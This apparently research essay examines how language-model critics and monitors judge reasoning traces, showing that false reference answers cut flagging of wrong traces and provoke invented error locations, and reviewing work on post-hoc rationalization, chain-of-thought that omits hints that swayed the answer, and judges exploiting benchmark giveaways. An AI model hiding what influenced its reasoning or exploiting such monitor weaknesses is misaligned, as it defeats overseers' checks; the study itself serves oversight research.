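The first swap certified the wrong answer in each of 82 wrong-answer traces as correct. In the notebook problem, this would mean telling the critic that eight notebooks is correct. The flagging rate was 0.659 lower than with the true certificate (95% interval 0.602 to 0.711), and all seven monitors flagged less. It was also 0.389 lower than with no answer, so the monitors did worse with a false answer that matched the trace than with none.

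The lost flags included correct diagnoses. In 177 cases, a monitor had named the exact first error while blind. When monitors were told that the trace's wrong answer was correct, they passed the trace in 98 of these cases, compared with only 2 when they were told the true answer.

The second swap used 50 clean traces for which another model had given a wrong answer to the same question. Telling the monitors that this wrong answer was correct raised the flagging rate by 0.580 (95% interval 0.451 to 0.699). Monitors newly flagged traces in 199 cases, and in 165 of these (82.9%) they placed the error in an interior step instead of the conclusion. According to the labels, those steps contained no errors.

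### Inferring an error and inventing its location

Much of this behaviour is defensible if the monitor trusts the certificate. Every trace in the collection with a wrong answer contained an error, so a mismatch with a reliable answer is close to proof that something went wrong. A match is weaker evidence in the other direction. The final answer was right in 24 of the 107 flawed traces and in all 130 clean ones, so Bayes' rule gives

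odds of an error after a match = (24/107) × odds before ≈ 0.22 × odds before.

A monitor that used these rates and put the probability of an error at 80% should lower it to 47% after a match, while one that started at 95% should lower it only to 81%. Withdrawing a tentative flag is therefore reasonable, but withdrawing a firm one is not. Some of the 98 lost diagnoses may have been tentative. But the task in the prompt was to find any false step, and a correct final answer is no reason to withdraw a flag when the monitor can show that an equation is false.

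A monitor told an answer that conflicts with a solution's can reasonably infer that the solution contains an error, but it needs more evidence to say which step is wrong. The conflicting answer can help it find a real mistake. If the solution has no mistakes, however, a monitor that names an intermediate step has made up the location to fit the answer it was told.

The prompt may have encouraged this, because monitors had to "locate the first erroneous step" and could leave the step blank only if there was no error. A monitor that inferred there was an error but couldn't find it had no suitable way to report that. Adding the option "there is an error, but I can't locate it" would be easy, and would show how many of the 165 false locations came from how the question was asked.

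The monitors may also have named steps they were already close to flagging. Without any answer, they wrongly flagged about a third of clean traces, so they were already prone to false alarms. The false certificate might have tipped them into reporting such a step, rather than leading them to invent an error that fit the answer. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these two explanations, and the result is the same for a developer who uses the step number to assign a penalty. Missed errors in the clean traces are a less likely explanation, since most of the 50 traces would have to contain one to account for a rise of 0.580.

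False certificates also occur by accident. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 benchmark questions, 16 of which had a reference answer that was wrong or physically defective. They corrected the answers before running the main conditions, but developers who take training answers straight from a benchmark might not. Their critic would then look for faults in sound solutions and approve solutions that share the benchmark's mistake.

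### How often the monitors named the right step

Monitors given a certified correct answer located the exact error more often, but mostly because they flagged more traces. When they named a step in a flawed trace, it was the right one about 42% of the time without an answer and 45% with the certified one. The additional traces were probably harder, since the monitors had missed them without the answer, so keeping the hit rate steady was a modest achievement.

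Better evidence that the answer helps comes from the 19 traces for which the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed on the first error. Monitors located that error exactly 38% of the time with no answer, 63% with a certified answer, and 69% when they gave a blind verdict before seeing the answer. The gain is much larger than the one on all flawed traces, though these traces are few and probably contain the clearest errors in the collection. The order may also matter, since monitors in both comparisons located errors best when they gave a blind verdict first, but part of that gain could come from having a second attempt.

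The people and models who made the labels also had access to the reference answer, which complicates this result. If knowing the answer makes labellers and monitors more likely to pick the same steps, they will agree more often even if the diagnoses don't improve. The lead author also had to settle the label in 16 of the 24 traces with a hidden error, so the labels for this small group are uncertain.

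The labels mark the first error in each solution, so a monitor can also lose credit for naming the step that produced the wrong number. In an example from the annotation rules, step 2 of a solution puts a body at height 2R instead of the R given in the question, and step 7 separately uses a wrong displacement that determines the numerical answer. The correct label is step 2, so a monitor that names step 7 is scored as wrong.

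### Graders given a false solution

An earlier experiment also found that models tended to defer to the solution they were given when marking. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark GPT-3.5's answers to 1,151 questions from school exams and university textbooks. The models marked each answer with no solution, with the true solution, and with a false one that DeepSeek-V3.2 had made by a small change such as flipping a sign or doubling a number. The average error of the models' combined mark, as a share of the marks available, was 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the true one and 0.316 with the false one. On five questions worth several marks each, all five models gave zero to an answer that human markers had given full marks.

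Models given the false solution still ranked the answers in much the same order as human markers did, so they weren't simply copying from it. The correlation with human marks was 0.772, compared with 0.849 when the models had no solution. The true solution reduced the number of wrong answers that all five models gave full marks from 13 to 2, but the number of correct answers that all five gave zero rose from 9 to 12. Some of those correct answers differed from the solution only in rounding or wording.

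These graders were partly following their instructions, which were to compare each answer with the solution and be strict. The monitors in the later experiment were told to do more than check whether the final answer matched, but they still judged by the final answer. The later result is therefore more troubling for anyone who relies on critics to check reasoning.

Models do not always follow the answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told thirteen models to grade answers to factual questions by a supplied reference, then replaced the reference with a wrong one. Correct grading meant following the reference even when it was wrong, and many models did not do this. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. A common mistake across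 the models was to reject an answer that matched the wrong reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the model's own answer.

Whether a critic defers to the answer it is given therefore seems to depend partly on whether it already knows the correct one. It usually won't on very hard physics questions, which are also the ones where a developer has most reason to supply an answer. But being able to find the error without help did little to stop a critic from deferring. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Fable 5 were the best monitors without an answer, flagging 84% and 83% of the wrong-answer traces. When the false certificate matched the trace, they flagged 27% and 19%.

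### Step ratings that follow the final answer

Ratings of individual steps are often higher when the final answer is right, which could be a sign of the same deference. In *OmniOPSD*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise emotions, sentiments and intentions in video clips. GPT-4o then rated each reasoning step in the model's 6,500 responses, following a procedure from *MME-Emotion* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). On average, GPT-4o rated 94.1% of the steps correct when the final prediction was right and 35.3% when it was wrong. It rated every step wrong in 1,460 of the 3,741 responses with a wrong prediction.

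Even a fair judge would produce some gap, because bad reasoning leads to wrong predictions. The last reasoning step also widens the gap, since it usually names the predicted emotion and so tends to be wrong whenever the prediction is. But the last step can't account for most of the gap, because in responses with a wrong prediction, GPT-4o rated even the first step correct only 38.4% of the time.

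GPT-4o also saw the true label while rating the steps. Its evidence about the sound came from another model's notes. That model had been told the true emotion and then listed the features of the audio that reflected it. If the true emotion was sadness, a step that reported a cheerful tone could contradict the notes because the model had been looking for signs of sadness. Knowledge of the outcome can therefore distort the evidence here before GPT-4o sees it. Zhang and colleagues did tell GPT-4o to reject a step only if it clearly contradicted the evidence, and five human experts who rated 373 steps agreed closely with its ratings. That agreement makes careless rating unlikely, but experts who know the true emotion could have the same bias.

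Cheng and colleagues conclude that the step ratings reflect agreement with the reference label as well as with the video. Their figures can't show how much each contributes, because responses with right and wrong predictions also differ in their reasoning. In the physics swap, only the certified answer changed, so differences in reasoning can't explain the change in verdicts. A comparable test would be to rate the same video responses again with a false label, and with audio notes from a model that had not seen any label.

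## Explanations written to fit a known answer

When the monitors in the physics experiment received a false certificate, they often blamed a sound step and gave a reason for blaming it. People also give reasons for things that did not happen. Psychologists have studied this mostly by asking people to explain their own choices.

### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the one they thought was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it had mattered, nearly all said no. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's accounts of what had influenced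 them resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. They concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory of what would cause it. Such an explanation can still be correct, particularly when the real cause is the obvious one.

Johansson and colleagues (2005) went further and secretly changed the choice itself, in an experiment described in *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then received the photograph and explained their choice. In 3 of 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness". Some participants gave reasons that fitted only the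 face they had rejected. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the reasons people gave for swapped and real choices did not differ significantly in certainty, specificity or emotionality.

If a participant says "I liked her earrings", the earrings may well be in the photograph, but they cannot explain why the participant picked the other photograph. A listener could not have told such reasons from the ones people gave for their real choices by how they sounded, but this doesn't show that the reasons for real choices were also false.

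People who don't notice that their choice was switched may still remember what they chose. Some of Johansson's participants mentioned features of the face they had originally picked. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014), 88 people rated faces on a ten-point scale, then saw their ratings, some of which had been changed by three points. They missed nearly 41% of these changes. But when the researchers told them that some ratings had changed and asked for the originals, they gave the altered rating in only 3% of trials. People can therefore explain a choice without using information they still have.

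A language model can also explain a choice that had no prior reason. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) tests this by telling models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. No choice existed at that stage, because every run had the same transcript and so the same model state. The models' later answers were spread across the ten options, and each explanation fit whichever option the model had named. When the researchers instead put a choice and a reason for it in the context beforehand, the models reported that reason accurately.

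### Training on rationales written with the answer

In 2022, researchers turned this ability into a training method. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had many questions with known answers but few worked solutions, so they had a model write its own solutions, or "rationales". Each round of the method has five steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
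2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model writes a new rationale.
4. The program keeps the new rationales that end in the correct answer and removes the hint, as if the model had worked without it.
5. The original model trains on both sets of rationales, and the trained model begins the next round.

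Zelikman and colleagues call step 3 rationalization. They added it because a model that trains only on its successes learns nothing from the questions it fails.

The benefit of the hints varied by task. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA (five-way multiple-choice questions), but only from 10.1% to 10.7% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Rationales written with a hint covered 8.5% of the training questions in CommonsenseQA but 0.5% in GSM8K, where the run with hints also lasted ten rounds longer. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence for or against hints. On addition problems, the hints mainly sped up learning, and accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

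The check in step 4 looks only at the final answer, so bad arguments can pass it. One question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The model argued that people wait for flights at an airport, then answered "train station", which the dataset counted as correct. This version of the model had also seen hints during training, and Zelikman and colleagues suggest that it had learned that the hinted answer was always right. In another rationale, the model argued that a small dog would bark up a tree because "Squirrels are not small dogs."

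Some probability theory helps to explain what the hint changes. Let x be the question, y the correct answer and r a rationale. If p describes how the model behaves without a hint, Bayes' rule gives

p(r | x, y) = p(r | x) × p(y | x, r) / p(y | x).

Sampling many unaided attempts and keeping those that reach y draws from this distribution, which favours rationales that lead to the answer and that the model might plausibly write on its own. Putting y in the prompt draws from a different distribution, which can include rationales the model would almost never write unaided. Zelikman and colleagues hoped this second distribution would be a better place to search for rationales for hard questions. It may be, but it also includes text that depends on already knowing the answer.

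### Right answers with the wrong steps

A question that takes several steps allows a more detailed check of a rationale. For example, if a question asks for the country where a film's director was born, a model told that the answer is Denmark could name the wrong Danish director, and its rationale would still end with the correct answer.

*Can LLMs Reconstruct Why an Answer Is Correct?*, a 2026 study, looked for errors of this kind using two collections of such questions. The first is HotpotQA with annotations from R4C, which record the facts needed for each answer and how they connect. The second is MuSiQue, whose questions take two to four steps, each depending on the one before. The study gave models a question and its correct answer, asked them to explain why the answer was correct, and compared their explanations with the reference reasoning step by step. It also sorted the questions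 by whether each model could answer them without help.

The explanations frequently failed to match the reference reasoning, even on questions the model had answered correctly on its own. Developers might therefore be wrong to assume that a model that can solve a problem can also explain the solution. Some mismatches could be other valid ways to reach the answer, but the study's error analysis also found missing key facts, flawed reasoning and irrelevant additions.

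Giving the models the supporting evidence along with the answer made their explanations much more accurate on HotpotQA, but the effect on MuSiQue was weaker and less consistent. This may be because the wording of a HotpotQA question often makes the steps obvious, so a model with the right passages has little left to work out. MuSiQue's longer chains of steps give a model more chances to connect the right facts incorrectly. A critic with a reference solution could make the same kind of mistake, because it would have all the correct steps but would still have to work out how they relate to the trace.

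Wrong explanations can also mislead a reader who has the evidence. In *What Do Rationales Communicate?* (2026), researchers altered the rationale that one part of a question-answering system passes to another. Paraphrasing the rationale rarely changed the system's final label, but swapping the people or places named in it changed the label in 34% of cases, and making it contradict the answer changed the label in 45%. On MuSiQue, swapped names changed the system's judgement of whether the evidence supported the answer for 37.5% of two-step questions and 48.5% of four-step questions. The system therefore seems to depend more on the explanation when a question takes more steps, which is also when the explanation is more likely to be wrong.

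### What a model learns from these rationales

An accurate rationale is not necessarily good training material. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B solve 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once with the correct answer and a request for reasoning that leads to it. They kept only solutions with the correct final answer, then trained one copy of the model on each set with the same settings.

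| Test | Accuracy after training on blind solutions | Accuracy after training on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Minerva (graduate-level science and mathematics) | 48.7% | 38.5% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (harder competition problems) | 71.7% | 44.4% |

The untrained model scored 95.2% on MATH-500, so training on the blind solutions barely changed its score, while training on the solutions written with the answer made it much worse. The solutions written with the answer were usually shorter, but length doesn't explain the gap. When Lee and colleagues cut the blind solutions to the same length, the model trained on them still scored 95.0%.

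Much of the harm came from stating the answer too early. With the answer in the prompt, the model stated it within the first 5% of its reasoning in 42% of solutions, compared with 13% without it. The copy trained on these solutions then tended to state an answer early on new problems, where it had not been given one. Lee and colleagues deleted the line where the answer first appeared from the solutions that stated it early. Training on the edited solutions gave 88.8% on MATH-500, up from 64.2% with the line included. The rest of the reasoning may therefore have been reasonably sound, and the drop in accuracy does not measure how much of it was false.

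The wording of the request mattered more than whether the model could see the answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result before stating it, the trained copy scored 90.7% instead of 78.9%. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7% and 94.3%. This is encouraging for outcome-aware critics because it suggests a developer can provide the answer without asking for an argument in its favour.

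These results conflict with STaR's less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues found no penalty on multiple-choice tests, and STaR's clearest gain from hints outside arithmetic was on multiple-choice questions. When Lee and colleagues used hints only for failed problems, as STaR does, the penalty was smaller, at 4.0 points. GPT-J also had far more to learn than Qwen3-8B. Lee and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which started at 79.6% on MATH-500. It reached 82.4% after training on solutions written with the answer and 89.7% after training on solutions written without it. Rationalization can therefore improve a model but still work less well than training on blind solutions, and comparing the result only with the model before this training would not show the difference.

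Telling a model to keep the answer out of its reasoning is a natural remedy, but Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, found that it can make the reasoning more dependent on the answer. They measured this dependence by how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next token, meaning a word or part of a word. For reasoning R with |R| tokens, question Q and answer A, the average reduction is

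(1/|R|) × Σ [H(next token | Q, text so far) − H(next token | Q, A, text so far)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced how many of the answer's words appeared in the reasoning, but raised this dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on the study's scale. Asking the model to plan the types of step first, such as "retrieve" or "infer", lowered it to 33.3. Peng and colleagues compare the failed instruction to telling someone not to think of a white bear, although their measurements do not show that the same mechanism is at work in a model.

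It is unclear why a similar instruction helped in Lee and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that their answers were mostly short mathematical results, while Peng and colleagues used whole responses to general chat queries, which can shape the reasoning in many more ways. Asking for a derivation instead of forbidding a disclosure may also help.

Peng and colleagues also report that Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025 fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after training on reasoning written with the answer. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer, because the training queries contained little comparable mathematics and the AIME results don't include a copy trained on reasoning written without the answer. They did compare the two kinds of training on a test of open-ended questions and found a small gap, with scores of 45.2 for reasoning written without the answer and 44.0 for reasoning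 written with it.

Even blind rationales can lower a model's accuracy. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B on rationales that GPT-3.5 had written and compared it with a copy trained on answers alone. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 of the 18 tasks, though they raised it by more than 40 points on each of four mathematics tasks. So a drop in accuracy after training on rationales is weak evidence of rationalization unless the comparison includes blind rationales for the same problems, as Lee and colleagues' does.

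### Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones

A rationale can match the reference reasoning and still be wrong about how the model got its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) treats reasoning as faithful if information passes from the prompt to the written reasoning, and from there to the answer. Under this definition, the reasoning must be necessary (changing it changes the answer), sufficient (it determines the answer) and complete (it includes everything in the prompt that affected the answer). No commonly used test covers all three conditions.

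Researchers can test whether a language model's stated reasoning leaves out a cause by asking a question with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favours option B. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning is incomplete. Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 and found that models often followed such hints without mentioning them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

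*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint and with each of six types of hint. A hint influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, and the share of these in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than size did. The rate also varied by type of hint, and models acknowledged a user's suggested answer 53.9% of the time.

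These percentages depend partly on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that suggested the user's view, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, though the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to dismiss.

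Young cites a result from Cornish and Rogers that may be the most relevant to critics who know the outcome. On 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A reference answer is a helpful hint, so if critics behave the same way, most will use the answer and write as though they had found the error by checking the work.

The stated reasons can be true even when an explanation omits the hint. A model might pick B because of the hint and then give a valid proof of B. An explanation that mentions the hint may still be unfaithful in other ways, and the test can detect only influences that the researchers planted.

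In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested whether altering a model's written reasoning changed its answer. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. According to Young, the influence of the reasoning on the answer varied substantially between tasks. A changed answer shows that the model was using the text, though perhaps along with other things it didn't write down. The answer could stay the same either because the model didn't use the text or because it detected the inserted mistake and corrected for it.

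For a critique, the test has to check whether the blamed step changes, because the final answer is already in the prompt and cannot depend on what the critic writes. In the notebook problem, a researcher could delete the critic's recalculation of the bill and see whether the critic still blames step 3. If so, the recalculation probably did not lead the critic to blame that step.

*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the reasoning a model gives after it has stated its answer. The paper's method, MATCHA, searches for changes to the question that spoil the reasoning without affecting the answer. It either inserts extra tokens or slightly alters the numbers that represent the question inside the model. In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons, and the inserted tokens look a little like the name of a fourth child. The model still answered 16, but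 its reasoning counted two extra balloons and reached 18.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the disturbance produced a correct answer with wrong reasoning in an average of 3.7% to 15.2% of the questions each model had originally answered correctly. These figures understate how often the reasoning was wrong when the answer stayed correct, because they are percentages of all those questions, including the many where the disturbance changed the answer. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the answer was correct with wrong reasoning in 14.7% of cases and correct with correct reasoning in 39.0%, so the reasoning was wrong in about 27% of the cases where the answer stayed correct.

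The disturbances were less selective than this might suggest. Even inserting random tokens produced wrong reasoning with a correct answer in 10.0% of Llama-3-8B's GSM8K cases. The highest rate, 33.1%, was on yes-or-no questions, where a model can easily be right by chance. The models are small and now old, and GPT-3.5 judged their reasoning. MATCHA shows that a correct answer can come with an explanation that doesn't support it, but it can't show how often this happens when a model reasons before answering. Critics who know the outcome are closer to the situation MATCHA tests, since they also have an answer before they start to explain.

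### When the evidence is on the page

A model that gives a false account of its own reasoning may still be right about someone else's. A reader can't check why a model chose option B without knowing what happened inside the model, but can check whether step 3 of the notebook solution attaches each price to the wrong item by comparing the equation with the question. The result is the same however the critic found the error.

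A model that critiques another model's work may also avoid the bias toward keeping its own answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to stick to an earlier answer when it was presented as their own. This tendency largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. A model that critiques its own failed attempt may therefore be biased, though a developer could try presenting the attempt as another model's work.

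But critics do not always use the evidence they have. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked models to grade mathematics solutions that reached the right answer through trivially flawed reasoning. Leading models scored as low as 48%, although they could solve the problems almost perfectly. People were only 6% worse at grading such solutions than at solving the problems. The models often worked out the answer themselves and checked whether the solution matched it, and some invented justifications for steps they had identified as odd. The paper also reports that the models' internal activity contained some information about whether the reasoning was valid, so, like the people who could recall their original ratings, the models had information that their explanations did not use.

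A fluent critique is therefore weak evidence that its diagnosis is true. In terms of odds,

odds after reading = odds before × P(this fluent | true) / P(this fluent | false).

If critics write equally well about real and imagined errors, the fraction is 1 and the quality of the writing is no evidence that an error is real. People came close to this in the choice-blindness experiments, where they gave about equally certain and specific reasons for a face they hadn't chosen as for one they had. Nobody has shown that the fraction is exactly 1 for current critics, but the fabricated step errors in the physics experiment and the invented justifications that Sun and colleagues found suggest that it isn't large.

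Detail is more useful if someone checks it. A reader can check both claims in "Step 3 gives 5p + 3n, but pens cost 3 euros" against the trace and the question, while "The solver lost track of the constraints" is much harder to test. Even a critique that quotes the trace accurately can blame the wrong step, as with the false claim that the notebook solver swapped the labels in the last line.

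## Language models asked which step of a failed agent run was to blame

A reader can check a critique of the notebook solution by rereading four lines. A critique of a failed agent run is harder to check because the run may have more than a hundred steps, in which several agents search the web, open files and pass results to one another. Checking one step can mean visiting the web page that the agent read. Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When collection to test whether language models can identify which step was to blame, and many later studies report scores on it.

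### Labels made by reading the logs

Who&When has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program assembled for each question, and they have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

Three experts divided up the logs. For each log, they named the responsible agent, the step and the reason, and noted whether they were sure. Each expert marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain. They then discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, and checked one another's work. The labelling took about 84 hours in total.

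A decisive error is defined as a step whose correction would turn the failure into a success, but the experts did not correct any steps or rerun the systems. They read the logs and chose the mistake that seemed most serious, a judgement that Zhang and colleagues call "subtle and even subjective at times". When a model's answer matches a label, it therefore matches the judgement of careful readers, but it is unknown how often those readers found the step that caused the failure.

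### With and without the reference answer

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. In the all-at-once method, GPT-4o read the whole log and named an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first one it classified as a mistake. In binary search, it predicted which half of the log contained the mistake, then repeated this on that half until one step remained. They ran each method with and without the reference answer. The table shows how often GPT-4o named the labelled step.

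| Method | Generated systems, with answer | Generated systems, without | Hand-crafted system, with answer | Hand-crafted system, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 12.50% | 13.53% | 5.26% | 3.51% |
| Step-by-step | 25.51% | 15.31% | 7.02% | 8.77% |
| Binary search | 23.98% | 16.59% | 6.90% | 6.90% |
| Random choice | 19.06% | 19.06% | 4.16% | 4.16% |

Zhang and colleagues write that the answer improved accuracy in every case, but their table shows this only for naming the responsible agent, where accuracy was 2 to 16 points higher with the answer in all six comparisons. For naming the step, the table has three gains, two losses and a tie. Each loss is about one log, too small to show that the answer did harm. The largest gain, for step-by-step judging of generated systems, is about thirteen logs out of 126, which suggests a real benefit but doesn't establish one.

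Even the judges that weren't given the answer had some information about the outcome. Asking a model which agent caused a failure, or which half of a log contains the mistake, reveals that the attempt failed. Only the step-by-step question, whether a given step is a mistake, doesn't reveal this. The comparison therefore mostly measures how much the answer helps a judge that can already infer there is an error, and it may understate the difference between a critic that is given the outcome and one that isn't.

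### Higher scores since 2025

GPT-4o's scores are now mainly of historical interest. These are some of the best results from 2026, all for judges without the reference answer:

| Judge | Generated systems | Hand-crafted system |
|---|---|---|
| BLADE | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| EMFA, using GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% |
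| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |

The two rows for direct prompting come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The percentages suggest that the test used only 28 hand-crafted logs, so 39.3% means 11 correct answers. With so few logs, the true rate could plausibly be from 24% to 58%.

In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) had a model identify which earlier messages each step relied on, then check whether the step had used them properly. In one run, a program correctly reported that Braintree and Honolulu were the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and later agents repeated the error. Identifying the connections between messages gave mixed results on its own, but adding the check on how each step used the earlier messages raised accuracy by 2.4 to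 3.4 points on all four sets of runs where Guo and colleagues tested it.

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called EMFA. GPT-4o traces how an error spread, shortlists up to four steps that may be to blame, and judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. With this method, GPT-4o scored 50% on the generated systems, compared with 15% in the 2025 step-by-step test, which means a newer model isn't needed for much of the progress.

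Some of EMFA's gain may come from following the labellers' conventions more closely. The method includes rules for recurring disputes, such as whether to blame the agent that wrote a plan or the one that carried it out. Rules like these can make a judge agree more often with the labels without making it better at identifying what caused the failure.

### High scores without a diagnosis

Researchers can avoid relying on readers' opinions by planting an error at a known step. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains thousands of runs with planted errors, and judges score much higher on it than on Who&When. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on a language model's internal states. It identified the right step in 91.4% of Who&When Pro runs after training on other runs from the same collection.

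Planted errors can leave traces of how they were made. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, the planted step was the only message that differed from the system's own record of its instructions. They removed the record before testing any judge. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, looked for such giveaways systematically, using four tests:

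- Input restriction: can a simple program predict the label from only part of the run, such as the text of a single step?
- Cue following: if the giveaway moves but the error stays where it is, does the judge's answer change?
- Residual accuracy: how often is the judge right on the runs that the simple program gets wrong?
- Aggregation: does the ranking of two judges survive a different mix of failures or a different way of scoring?

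For the input restriction test, Xu and Gao trained a classifier that scored each step by the words in it, without seeing the task or any other step, so it could not compare a claim with earlier evidence. It still found the planted error in all 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8% of the ALFAgent errors.

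The ALFAgent runs contained a second clue to which step was at fault. Who&When Pro planted each error by adding an instruction at one step and then letting the agent continue, but the later steps contained no written reasoning. Choosing the last step with written reasoning was therefore correct in 310 of the 311 runs.

Xu and Gao then trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the ALFAgent labels. Both scored at least 99.7% on runs they had not trained on. The empty steps after the error gave away its location, so Xu and Gao filled them with plausible reasoning about the task. The 1.5B model then lost 98 to 99 points and the 8B model lost 31 to 36. The new text may also have made the task harder, but that can't explain most of the loss, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were not trained on the labels, lost only 4 and 9 points, and the single-step classifier lost 9.

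When the trained judges used reasoning, they rarely switched to the new last step (at most 26 of 310 cases), and their other wrong answers were also steps after the error. A developer who checked only whether the answers followed the giveaway would have missed how much the judges depended on it.

The other two tests show how an average can hide what a judge is good at. AFTraj, another collection, mixes planted errors with mistakes that agents made on their own. A classifier that saw only the current step's words and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of its 163 errors, but only 36 of these were the same. The classifier led by 17.6 points on planted errors, and GPT-4.1 led by 34.5 points on natural ones. If w is the share of planted errors, the two tie when

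17.6 × w = 34.5 × (1 − w), or w ≈ 0.66.

The share in AFTraj's test set happens to be 66.3%. With mostly natural failures, GPT-4.1 would have been clearly ahead.

A high score is therefore weak evidence of correct diagnosis until someone shows that a simple program can't match it without diagnosing anything. Good judges don't necessarily rely on giveaways. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 depended little on where the reasoning stopped, though they also scored far below what the giveaways allowed. The words that the single-step classifier picked up might also be evidence of the mistake itself, since an agent that plans to use a CD in place of a cellphone has stated its error openly. Xu and Gao say their tests can't distinguish such evidence from traces left by planting the error.

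Xu and Gao did not audit the original Who&When, whose failures all occurred naturally. The lower scores on it suggest that its labels are harder to guess, and a result from Guo and colleagues fits this. Steps that their check flagged for misusing sources were the labelled error 59.5% of the time in the Magentic-One runs with planted errors, but only 11.9% of the time across Who&When. Developers who train a critic on planted errors, which are easy to make, should therefore test it on natural ones.

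### When experts blame different steps

With natural failures, someone again has to decide which step was to blame. Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures can defensibly be blamed on more than one step. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web before writing any code, while another has no objection to starting with code, so they blame different steps.

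Three experts independently read 289 failed runs for a study by In and colleagues and marked every step they thought had led to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, exactly two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

These figures probably overstate disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and an expert with a low threshold would mark many that the others considered minor. Agreement was higher in the 2026 benchmark *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, which had experts identify the step where the failure began. Their first independent labels scored 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the agent, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

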